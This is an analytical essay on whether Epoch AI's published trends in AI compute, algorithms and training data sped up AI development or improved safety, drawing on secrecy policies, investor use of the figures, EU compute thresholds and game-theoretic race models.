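Epoch AI requires people to justify withholding information, whereas Conjecture requires them to justify publishing it. Conjecture explained its strictness by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. That figure is 74% if each person's chance is 99%, and 4% if it is 90%.

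Conjecture also addressed Sevilla's worry about lying by telling its staff to say openly, if asked, that they follow a secrecy policy, and to explain why. They may say that secret projects exist without saying what they are. This works only if the policy is public, because then admitting to it reveals nothing about any particular project. Conjecture has said that many people supported the policy in private but that no other organisation publicly committed to a similar one. It is also unclear what the policy implied for forecasters. One reader asked what to do when trying to convince a friend that advanced AI was coming soon, which is difficult without discussing what AI can do.

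Wasil and colleagues looked for guidance in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, where researchers have debated what to publish for much longer. They recommended that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, have researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps would let researchers prove later that they had made a finding first, which would remove one reason to rush to publish.

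The critics' best argument for caution is that a withheld finding can be released later, but a published one can't be taken back, which is a reason to wait when the effects are very uncertain. They also cited the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide for everyone when each can act alone. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to use whatever the careful ones publish.

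Two of their other points weaken the case against Epoch AI. They acknowledged that restrictions can shut out safety researchers who would have found flaws. They also expected publication policies to affect when AGI arrives much less than they affect racing between companies. If a company delays AGI only slightly by hiding its own methods, a nonprofit probably couldn't delay it much by hiding a chart of estimates, though hiding the chart might still affect racing.

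### Other objections before 2025

Few other objections are on record. Many safety researchers read Epoch AI's posts on LessWrong, so any complaints would probably have appeared there. In the thread under the 2022 compute paper, commenters questioned Sevilla and colleagues about which models they had included and suggested other things to measure. Under the forecast of when training text would run out, they discussed whether text written by AI would spoil the data for later models. Under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they argued about what the findings meant for a pause in AI development. None of them said that Epoch AI should have withheld the results. Epoch's post about its 2022 impact report seems to have drawn no comments.

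These are only some of Epoch AI's threads from the period, and people who worry about spreading information may prefer to complain in private. Daniel Filan did ask Sevilla about acceleration in an October 2024 interview, but he didn't press it as an objection.

*Big Picture AI Safety* gives weak evidence on the same point. Between March 2023 and February 2024, its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked, among other things, what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. The most common answers included relying too much on theory, being too insular and supporting the leading AI companies in a way that led to racing. Publishing trend research is not among the common themes listed. But the author could not get anyone from MIRI to take part, and people with MIRI's views were among the most likely to object to publishing it.

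There was therefore no movement against Epoch AI before 2025, only one well-put question in 2022, a polite follow-up and a general habit of caution that some of the same people shared.

### Three rules applied to three results

Selective disclosure is easier to judge by looking at particular results. In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers published the doubling time of training compute, an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and a forecast of when training text will run out. They could have followed any of three rules: publish everything, publish everything except the analysis of bottlenecks, or share the work privately first with grantmakers, regulators and safety researchers.

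Leaving the bottleneck analysis out of the paper on compute doubling time would have changed almost nothing, because the paper describes how fast compute grew, not what will stop it. The choice is therefore between publishing the paper and sharing it privately. Lennart Heim did tell a commenter that the team was looking into how much of the growth came from cheaper computing and how much from higher spending. That is closer to a bottleneck analysis, since spending can't grow forever.

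Publishing everything looks like the right choice here. Sharing the research privately would have reduced the attention it drew, but also made it somewhat less accurate. StellaAthena, a stranger on a public forum, criticised the category of large-scale models, which led the team to test other cut-offs. A private circle might have missed the problem. The finding might also have leaked, because "compute doubles every six months" is easy to repeat, and by Conjecture's arithmetic a circle of 30 fairly discreet people would probably let it out. The number would then have spread without the dataset, the confidence interval or the discussion of the cut-off.

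Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied more than a hundred image-recognition models and found that improvements in algorithms had been worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a wide confidence interval of four to 25 months. It attributes roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

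Algorithmic progress adds to the growth in compute. If compute doubles every six months and algorithms supply another doubling every nine, then 18 months bring three doublings from compute and two from algorithms. Together these raise what researchers call effective compute 32-fold, which is one doubling every 3.6 months. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different sets of models.

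A developer can't do much with such a rate, because it doesn't show how to make a better algorithm. The split between compute, algorithms and data might count as bottleneck analysis, together with the finding that over three-quarters of the algorithmic gains came from using compute better and the rest from using data better. A cautious editor might cut this, but people in AI safety found it the most useful part. In the thread, one commenter argued that a ban on training runs above the current size would at best double the time until advanced AI arrives, because algorithms would go on improving. Another replied that algorithms improve only because researchers run a lot of experiments, which take compute. A third thought that large experiments probably mattered to some extent, so a pause would slow things more than the first commenter had implied. They didn't settle how much a pause would slow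 progress, which anyone who advocates one needs to know, but they would have had much less to argue about without the published split.

Even MIRI, which once withheld most of its research by default, has since published work of this kind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from its governance team, estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from twofold to 200-fold. MIRI evidently considers such rates safe to publish, or at least worth the risk.

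*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the total stock of text and images in the world. It projected dataset growth in two ways, by extending the historical trend and by working out how much data developers should want, given the compute they are likely to have.

| Type of data | Historical growth continues: median (90% interval) | Projection from compute: 90% interval |
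|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2034 to 2048 |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2032 to 2049 |

Developers commonly train language models on high-quality text, and the forecast predicted a shortage of it in about two years. Of Epoch AI's first-year results, this one was the most likely to help a company work around an obstacle.

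But the whole forecast is a bottleneck analysis, and without that analysis it would contain little more than the growth of datasets. The team couldn't have cut only the hints about solutions either. They give readers a short list of things to try, but without them readers would take the forecast's dates to mean that scaling was nearly over. Epoch's summary on LessWrong explained that the dates were less alarming than they looked because developers might learn to use data more efficiently, generate synthetic data, or extract good text from poor sources. For these reasons, the team put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, a figure it got by polling some of its members.

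The difficulty is general. According to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which covers a later version of the forecast, a key question for predicting AI progress is whether anything other than compute will become the binding constraint. Predicting when AI will reach a given level requires a view on what might hold it back, and leaving that out makes the forecast worse.

Naming a remedy, though, is different from explaining how to apply it. One commenter in the same thread knew how developers of translation software had screened out web pages that were themselves machine translations. When asked for the method, the commenter said only that it had been automatic and declined to give details, because it might not have been published. The commenter was also disclosing selectively, and withheld the part that would have saved an engineer time. Epoch AI's remarks on synthetic data were much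 vaguer than that.

Sharing the forecast privately first would have been the most defensible form of restraint. Grantmakers could have used the 20% estimate in their own forecasts, and the delay would have been reversible, as Wasil and his co-authors recommend. But the delay would have helped only if it had kept AI companies from noticing the shortage, and they were the ones using up the text. By June 2024, according to *The Data Wall is Important*, there were rumours that the top firms were looking for ways around the limit, including models that generate their own training data. The bottleneck argument predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that a company about to run out of text will look for more whether or not it has read a forecast.

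Epoch AI wasn't the first to raise the subject in public, either. Earlier in 2022 DeepMind had published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how much data a model of a given size should be trained on, and Epoch AI used them for its projection from compute. The LessWrong post *Chinchilla's wild implications* had already used the same laws to argue that training data would soon become the bottleneck.

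## Whether AI companies and investors would have known anyway

The effect of publishing depends on counterfactual availability, meaning whether the same people would have learned the same information at about the same time anyway. If they would have, publishing does little good or harm. A company that trains language models, for example, finds out from its own engineers that training text is running short. When Sevilla told Filan that companies already know much of what Epoch AI publishes, he was claiming high availability for that one group of readers.

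Epoch AI's data helps regulators because they can't see inside AI companies, but most investors can't either, so the data helps them too. In his 2025 essay on Epoch AI, Sevilla wrote that to his knowledge no other organisation occupies its niche. If he is right, Epoch AI deserves more credit for what officials do with its data, but it also bears more responsibility for what investors do with it.

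### What the AI companies knew

An AI company knows its own training compute because it pays for the chips and decides how long to run them. The companies also did most of the basic research on scaling. OpenAI published its compute chart in 2018 and its scaling laws for language models in 2020, and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. Epoch AI built on these results, so it mostly learned the general laws of scaling from the companies.

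AI companies know much less about one another than about themselves. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute from competitors as well as the public, so Google could in principle have learned something from Epoch AI's estimate. But the estimate is very rough, and competitors probably had better sources, since they hire each other's staff and buy from the same few chip makers.

Comparisons between finished models are more useful to AI companies. Anthropic, for example, adapted an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic has the staff to collect the public scores itself, but Epoch AI saved it some work and gave it a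 ready-made method. This probably did not bring forward Anthropic's next model by much.

Unlike the leading companies, a start-up that has never trained a large model has no training records of its own, and those companies now publish less about their methods than they used to. Such a start-up could learn from Epoch AI's cost estimates how much money it would need to compete at the frontier. It would still have to raise that money, so the estimates' effect on scaling would depend mainly on its investors.

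### Google, Nvidia and the use of a citation

According to Epoch AI, Google and Nvidia both mentioned its work in 2023. In its February announcement of Bard, *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google wrote that the scale of the largest AI computations "is doubling every six months". Google didn't name Epoch AI in that sentence, but the figure loosely matches Epoch AI's 2022 paper, which gave that rate for ordinary models rather than the largest ones.

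The figure can't have prompted Bard. In the same announcement, Google says it reorganised around AI six years earlier and unveiled LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, two years earlier. Google used the figure to tell the public how fast the field was moving.

The other mention was on Nvidia's blog in late 2023. Merritt's *Why GPUs Are Great for AI* quoted Epoch AI's view that GPUs are the dominant computing platform for machine learning. Nvidia makes most of those GPUs and would have known this without Epoch. The quotation was useful to Nvidia because the judgement came from outside the company, and Merritt introduced Epoch as "an independent research group". He also claimed, without giving a source, that the complexity of AI models was growing tenfold a year, so Nvidia's marketing would evidently have cited rapid growth even without Epoch's research.

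In both cases companies cited Epoch AI, but neither case shows that Epoch AI's work caused anything the companies did. The work more likely influences the companies' readers, which is the worry about attention that ofer raised in 2022. A customer or shareholder may believe an independent figure more readily than a sales claim. The argument that companies already know doesn't address this, because the customer may not have known.

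### Governments had fewer substitutes

Officials had little experience of their own to draw on, since a government that doesn't train large models has no records of its own showing what one costs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters by researchers who included Epoch AI staff, found that private industry's machines had outpaced those of governments and universities.

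Governments had other ways of finding out, but each had a drawback. They could order companies to report their training runs, as the United States did in 2023, but drafting such an order requires knowing roughly which models it will cover. They could read the Stanford AI Index, but the Index relied on Epoch AI for a joint report on the cost of AI development. They could commission the research, but that takes time and requires an official to think of the question first. Britain's technology ministry discussed Epoch AI's public work in its 2023 paper *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* and also consulted Epoch AI directly.

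Without Epoch AI's publications, governments would probably have had the least access to this information. They would have learned the main facts eventually, since OpenAI's 2018 study was free to read, but later and in less detail.

### Investors and the companies' own pitches

Investors fall somewhere between the two. AI companies seeking money have a strong incentive to show prospective backers rapid growth, and a large investor in OpenAI or Anthropic can ask for confidential figures that Epoch AI won't see. These investors could probably have learned about the trends without Epoch AI. A pension fund or an individual who buys shares in chip makers can't get those figures and relies on company accounts, analysts and the press.

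A company's pitch is also less trustworthy than an independent estimate. Epoch AI's numbers can confirm the pitch, which might encourage investment, or correct it. Its 2022 doubling time was much longer than OpenAI's, and its forecast that high-quality text would run short gave investors a reason to hesitate. Whether the numbers encourage or discourage investment depends on what they are and what the investor believed before.

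The 2025 supercomputer study shows how hard it is to inform policymakers without also informing investors. It projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost about $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. Its researchers wanted to help policymakers assess such trends, but the power estimate could be useful both to a grid planner and to someone deciding whether to buy shares in a power company.

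Sevilla's argument that companies already know is therefore mostly sufficient for large AI companies. For investors, Epoch AI would have to argue instead that they would have learned the same things from the companies, that their decisions hardly affect the pace of AI, or that the benefits to everybody else outweigh any speedup they cause. The first is plausible for well-connected investors.

### What clients pay for

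Investors' willingness to pay is some evidence of what they lacked. Epoch AI had close contact with industry early on, and its impact report for 2022 already named Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborators. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page on its website, lists later clients and partners, including these:

| Group | Client or partner | Dates | Work listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI | 2024 to 2026 | Building the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, auditing its data, and a verifier for a set of open problems |
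| | Google DeepMind | 2024 to 2026 | A joint report, model evaluations, and a test of a mathematics assistant |
| | xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| | Anthropic | 2024 | A small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs | 2025 to 2026 | Consultations |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on how reinforcement learning scales |
| Public bodies | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2024 to 2025 | Consultations |
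| | UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 2025 | Analysis of GPU generations |
| | EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations |
| Energy | EPRI, an electricity research institute | 2024 to 2025 | Joint report on the power demand of AI training |

AIA Labs is the AI unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, which AI companies now use on language models on a large scale. Epoch AI may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so other small clients may be missing.

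The AI companies mostly bought tests of their models. Unless the joint report with Google DeepMind was about trends, none of them appears on the list as a buyer of trend research. The investors, public bodies and energy institute bought trend research or advice. This fits Sevilla's claim that companies know the trends already and that outsiders do not. It also shows that some of the outsiders were investors. (The evidence is weak on the companies' side, since they can download Epoch AI's public data for nothing and don't need to appear on a list of clients.)

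Clients also get private reports, which apply Epoch AI's work to their own "strategic situation", and commissioned work such as summaries of its research on scaling. The defence of open publication doesn't extend to the private reports, because they give one reader an advantage over the rest. By contrast, anyone can download Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which is updated daily, so a fund gets a cluster's estimated cost and power draw no sooner than a journalist does.

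It is less clear whether private reports accelerate AI more than public ones. A hedge fund pays more for information its competitors lack, but it moves only its own money when it trades on that information. Published figures are worth less to each investor but reach far more of them. The free dataset is therefore probably the greater concern for critics worried about acceleration, while the consultations are the greater concern for those worried about fairness.

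### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

The best-known investor to have used Epoch AI's figures is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. Two months later, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He wrote that everything in the essay came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip".

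Much of the public information was Epoch AI's. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and takes four things from Epoch AI:

- estimates of the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4
- growth in training compute of about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year
- a similar rate of improvement in algorithms, from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers and a later one of language models
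- a survey which found that techniques such as giving a model tools are often worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute

Over four years, the two growth rates together give a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about 100,000-fold, partly because he thought companies might build computing clusters costing $100 billion or more. He based that view in part on rumours about Microsoft and OpenAI.

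He simplified the figures slightly. A doubling of compute every six months is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and the nine-month doubling for image algorithms is about 0.4. He rounded both to 0.5, which leaves the total unchanged. He simplified GPT-4's compute more, giving a range whose top is five times its bottom, although Epoch AI's database allows for an error of about 30-fold in either direction.

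He might have written much the same essay without Epoch AI. He could have taken GPT-3's compute from OpenAI's paper and an older compute trend from the company's 2018 study. As a former OpenAI employee, he presumably also knew more about GPT-4 than he was free to publish. Epoch AI's estimates let him make an insider's case with numbers that anyone could check, so they probably affected how persuasive he was more than what he believed.

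Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reported for Fortune that Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, as his essay appeared. The fund's regulatory filings record its first sale to investors that November. So he used Epoch AI's figures in public before he took investors' money, though perhaps not before he had planned the fund, since some former colleagues suspected that he had begun preparing it while still at OpenAI.

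An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well for outsiders. This is close to Sevilla's account of who already knew about the trends, but here the outsiders included investors, who passed the essay around eagerly. Aschenbrenner wrote that "barely anyone is pricing all this in", meaning that share prices did not yet reflect the trends. He had an interest in saying so, since his fund stood to profit if the market was wrong. But if he was right, Epoch AI's charts had been public for two years without changing investors' minds much, until his essay used them to make an argument.

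Some safety researchers resented this because they felt he had turned arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some of them thought he had "sold out". Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people would hear them.

By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Its holdings included Intel, Broadcom and the power company Vistra. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it had lost 67% in a month and was still up 80% on the year. These returns don't measure what trend data is worth. One of the fund's best-timed positions was about $459 million in Intel call options (contracts that pay off if the share price rises). The US government and Nvidia later invested in Intel, and no chart of training compute could have predicted those investments.

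The fund also bets mostly on existing shares. When it buys Broadcom shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not to Broadcom. High share prices can help a company raise money later, but that effect is weaker than paying for a data centre. Even if the fund had given its whole $1.5 billion to the largest technology companies in 2025, it would have added less than 0.4% to what four of them spent that year.

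Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster whom Aschenbrenner thanked in the essay and later hired as director of research, gave Epoch AI $100,000 in March 2023, more than a year before the fund existed. Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Both evidently valued its work, but the donations don't show whether that work changed any of their trades.

### How much time extra spending could buy

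If publishing trend research does raise investment in AI, the extra spending can be converted into time. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment-style memo, puts planned capital spending by the four largest technology companies at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, which implies about $410 billion for 2025.

If spending multiplies by 1.77 every year and a publication raises it permanently by a fraction *x*, the new curve reaches each level earlier than the old one. The time gained, Δ, is how long the old curve would have taken to grow by the same fraction:

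1.77^Δ = 1 + *x*, so Δ = ln(1 + *x*) / ln 1.77

A 1% rise gives Δ = 0.00995 / 0.571 = 0.0174 years, or about 6 days. A 10% rise gives 0.167 years, or about two months.

One per cent of $725 billion is more than $7 billion, so a six-day acceleration would require one nonprofit's charts to have caused more than $7 billion of spending in a single year. Giving away all of Aschenbrenner's $1.5 billion fund in 2025 would have produced an acceleration of a little over two days.

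The result also depends on the growth rate. If spending were growing by 30% a year, a permanent 1% increase would put it two weeks ahead and a 10% increase more than four months ahead, because slower growth takes longer to produce the same increase. A publication might also change the growth rate instead of the level. If it raised growth from 77% to 78% a year, the gap would widen every year and reach about 18 days after five years.

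By this calculation, even a surprisingly large effect on spending would bring it forward by only weeks or months while spending grows this fast. Nobody has measured the actual value of *x*, which could be zero or even negative if the charts put investors off. Faster spending also may not speed up AI progress by the same amount. The four companies' budgets cover buildings, electrical equipment and chips that run finished products as well as chips that train new models, and AI also improves through better algorithms, which may not arrive any sooner when companies buy more chips. The figure for 2026 is a plan, and growth of 77% will not continue for many years.

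### What evidence of influence would look like

An investment memo would be useful evidence if Epoch AI's figure were part of the reason for the decision. The summary of Galileo Research's memo credits Epoch AI for its figure of about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity. But the memo also cites figures from Goldman Sachs and the property firm JLL, and its case for a spending boom would be much the same without Epoch AI's. A memo showing that an investor used Epoch AI's cost trend to decide how much to invest would be much stronger evidence.

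Testimony could also show influence. Graham Duncan, a hedge fund investor who put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund and now advises it, told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative". He also said the fund bought shares in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and other investors panicked. An analyst at a large technology fund reportedly argued against selling because "Leopold says it's fine". If the story is accurate, a reading of AI trends influenced other people's investments. But Duncan has a stake in the fund's reputation, and the reading was Aschenbrenner and Shulman's, not Epoch AI's. Sworn testimony from an executive that an Epoch AI report had changed a budget would be much stronger evidence.

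The remaining kind of evidence is timing. If a company raised its plans soon after a publication, and others that already knew the figures did not, the publication would be a likely cause. Epoch AI's widely read 2024 report on scaling to 2030 is a poor test because companies were already discussing the gigawatt campuses it analysed. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in his 2024 essay that boardroom plans were already gaining a zero every six months. When total spending grows by 77% in a year, a 1% effect would be too small to see in the totals. Detecting it would require internal documents, such as board papers or chip orders with the reasons attached.

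## Whether wider knowledge of AI trends makes development safer

Even if Epoch AI's charts bring AI forward by a few days or weeks, publishing them could be worth it if they also make AI development safer. As with the claim of harm, the evidence would have to show that somebody acted differently, in this case more safely, because the data was public. The best-documented possible example is the European Union's rule on large AI models. An opposing theoretical argument, nine years older than Epoch AI, is that in some models of a technology race, competitors who know more take more risks.

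### From a trend line to a European rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model may pose a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that. Since August 2025 the Act has required the developer of such a model to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

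Epoch AI's researchers had already argued that compute is easier to measure than risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a cloud provider can check a model's training compute without seeing its design. A company that cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern. Some alternative measures come too late to trigger regulation. Capability tests need a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until the model is on the market. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter, then use closer tests to decide which precautions a developer must take.

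It helps a regulator choosing a compute threshold to know how many models exceed a given level now and how many will in a year, and both can be estimated from Epoch AI's database. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre drew on a pool of 15 outside experts for advice on the EU AI Act. This work produced a study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025), also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. The study used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. The forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

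They thought regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They wrote that the existing threshold would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The forecast had an 80-fold range, but even its lowest figure was above 20, which was enough to show that the existing threshold would cover more models than they recommended focusing on. It would be much less help in choosing between, say, 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

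The growth rate also affects how often the threshold needs to change. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator who reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for roughly a doubling. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would offset only that much growth.

Regulators can't tell from trend data whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Because algorithms are improving, training a model with a given ability takes less compute every year. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of ability should therefore lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to watch only the frontier should raise it. Erben and colleagues prefer to watch the frontier, partly because a regulator can examine only so many models. They also warn that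 the link between compute and ability is weakening. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that greatly improved its reasoning, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected a year earlier.

Another problem is that companies can manipulate rules that rely on this data. If a threshold depends on the largest known training run, a company can announce a bigger run to push the threshold up. Erben and colleagues expect this sort of strategic disclosure under any method of updating the threshold. Independent estimates are a partial defence. The study suggests comparing each model's benchmark scores with its reported compute and investigating any model that does unusually well. Epoch AI already does the reverse when it infers missing compute figures from scores. However, a model may also do well because its developer found a better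 algorithm, so an unusually high score would justify further questions but not much more.

This is the clearest link from Epoch AI's data to policy, but it has gaps. The study is advisory, and its opening pages say it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Two of its authors had helped found Epoch AI, so their choice of data is weak evidence of what an independent official would have used. They would also have had the data even if Epoch AI had never published it. Publication does let a developer who disputes the count check it, and it lets the Commission update the count after the experts have left.

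There has been little time to see whether better thresholds lead to safer models. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's order, which contained the 10²⁶ threshold, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. If officials did take that number from Epoch AI's data, as Sevilla suspected, the benefit didn't last long.

### Consultations and endorsements

Epoch AI advised the Joint Research Centre and Britain's technology ministry in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In its report on that year, Epoch AI calls this "a direct impact on government policies" but gives no example of a policy that changed. The consultations show that officials wanted the information, but officials can ask for advice and then do what they had already planned.

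Endorsements are weaker evidence, because Epoch AI chose which ones to print and would not have included a researcher who thought that its charts encouraged scaling. In its impact report for 2022, Epoch AI quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calling it "one of the coolest (and in my opinion underrated) research orgs" for understanding trends. He praised its careful measurement but did not mention safety or any decision he had made differently.

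One endorsement in the following year's report is more useful. The endorser had several times suspected errors in Epoch AI's results, "only to discover when going through their notebooks that they had it right." This is a small argument for openness, since nobody can check the notebooks behind a private briefing. It supports the claim that the data is good, but it doesn't show that good data makes AI safer, which the race models give a reason to doubt.

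### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (Shulman later donated to Epoch AI, so he presumably did not think the result told against its work.) The model has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
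3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

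When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and calculates the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, or ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut, and both choose complete safety.

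If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half of that capability. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win, while a weak team takes more risks. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is 33%.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The rival would do this because a 20% chance of success is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of the gap, which makes the risk of disaster 70%. If the leader had not known its rival's capability, it would have chosen 0.75, with a risk of 25%.

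Public knowledge can also help. If the rival's capability were 0.2 instead of 1.2, it could not catch up even by dropping all its precautions, so a leader who knew this would choose complete safety. Under private knowledge, the same leader would still run a 25% risk. Over all possible pairs, however, public knowledge does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones, and the average risk is 42%.

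The paper's formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, but it is safer than private knowledge in the last row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others.

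### What changes when luck matters

The highest score always wins in that model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. In their version two states race to build a military technology, and a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

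e^(m*k*₁) / (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

In both papers, not knowing one's own capability is at least as safe as knowing it, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high and small leads are decisive. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the race is less decisive. In their main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6.

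This is because cutting corners helps less when luck plays a larger part. Two states that know they are equally capable then gain little from it, and both quickly become more careful as m falls. States that know only their own capability adjust much more slowly, because the weak ones still suspect they are behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup. But public information had the reverse effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that the race was close. These cases help explain the mechanism but don't test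 it, because the paper uses one example for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge.

### How well trend data fits the models

In the public version of both models, rivals know each other's capability exactly when they choose how careful to be. Epoch AI's figures come later and are much rougher. Its GPT-4 entry, for example, appeared after GPT-4 did and is among its least certain. In the example above, the leader cut its safety to 0.3 only because it knew that its rival was at 1.2. With only a vague estimate, its situation would be closer to the private-knowledge case. Armstrong and colleagues mention the possibility of fuzzy information but leave it for others to work out.

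Compute is also not the same as capability. A ranking of AI systems by benchmark score is closer to the information in the race models than a chart of how fast compute has grown across the whole field. So if the race argument applies to Epoch AI at all, it applies more to its comparisons of finished AI systems, which companies can also make themselves by testing one another's products.

A footnote in the 2013 paper applies most closely to trend research. Armstrong and colleagues admit that it seems odd for a team not to know its own capability, but reply that AI researchers at the time were in roughly that position, because they knew what resources they had but not how difficult AI would be to build or which approach would work. Scaling laws and compute trends reduce this ignorance by letting a company estimate roughly what its money will buy. In the first row of the table, the risk rises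 from zero to 33% when teams learn their own capability, a larger increase than when that knowledge goes from private to public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a related worry. They suggest that states which feel certain about a technology will also tend to believe the race for it is decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one first. The paper does not discuss published trend data, but a smooth trend relating compute to ability could make AI seem more predictable, as the bomb had become by 1942. This argument is weaker when applied to Epoch AI, because AI companies discovered the scaling laws and published them before Epoch AI existed.

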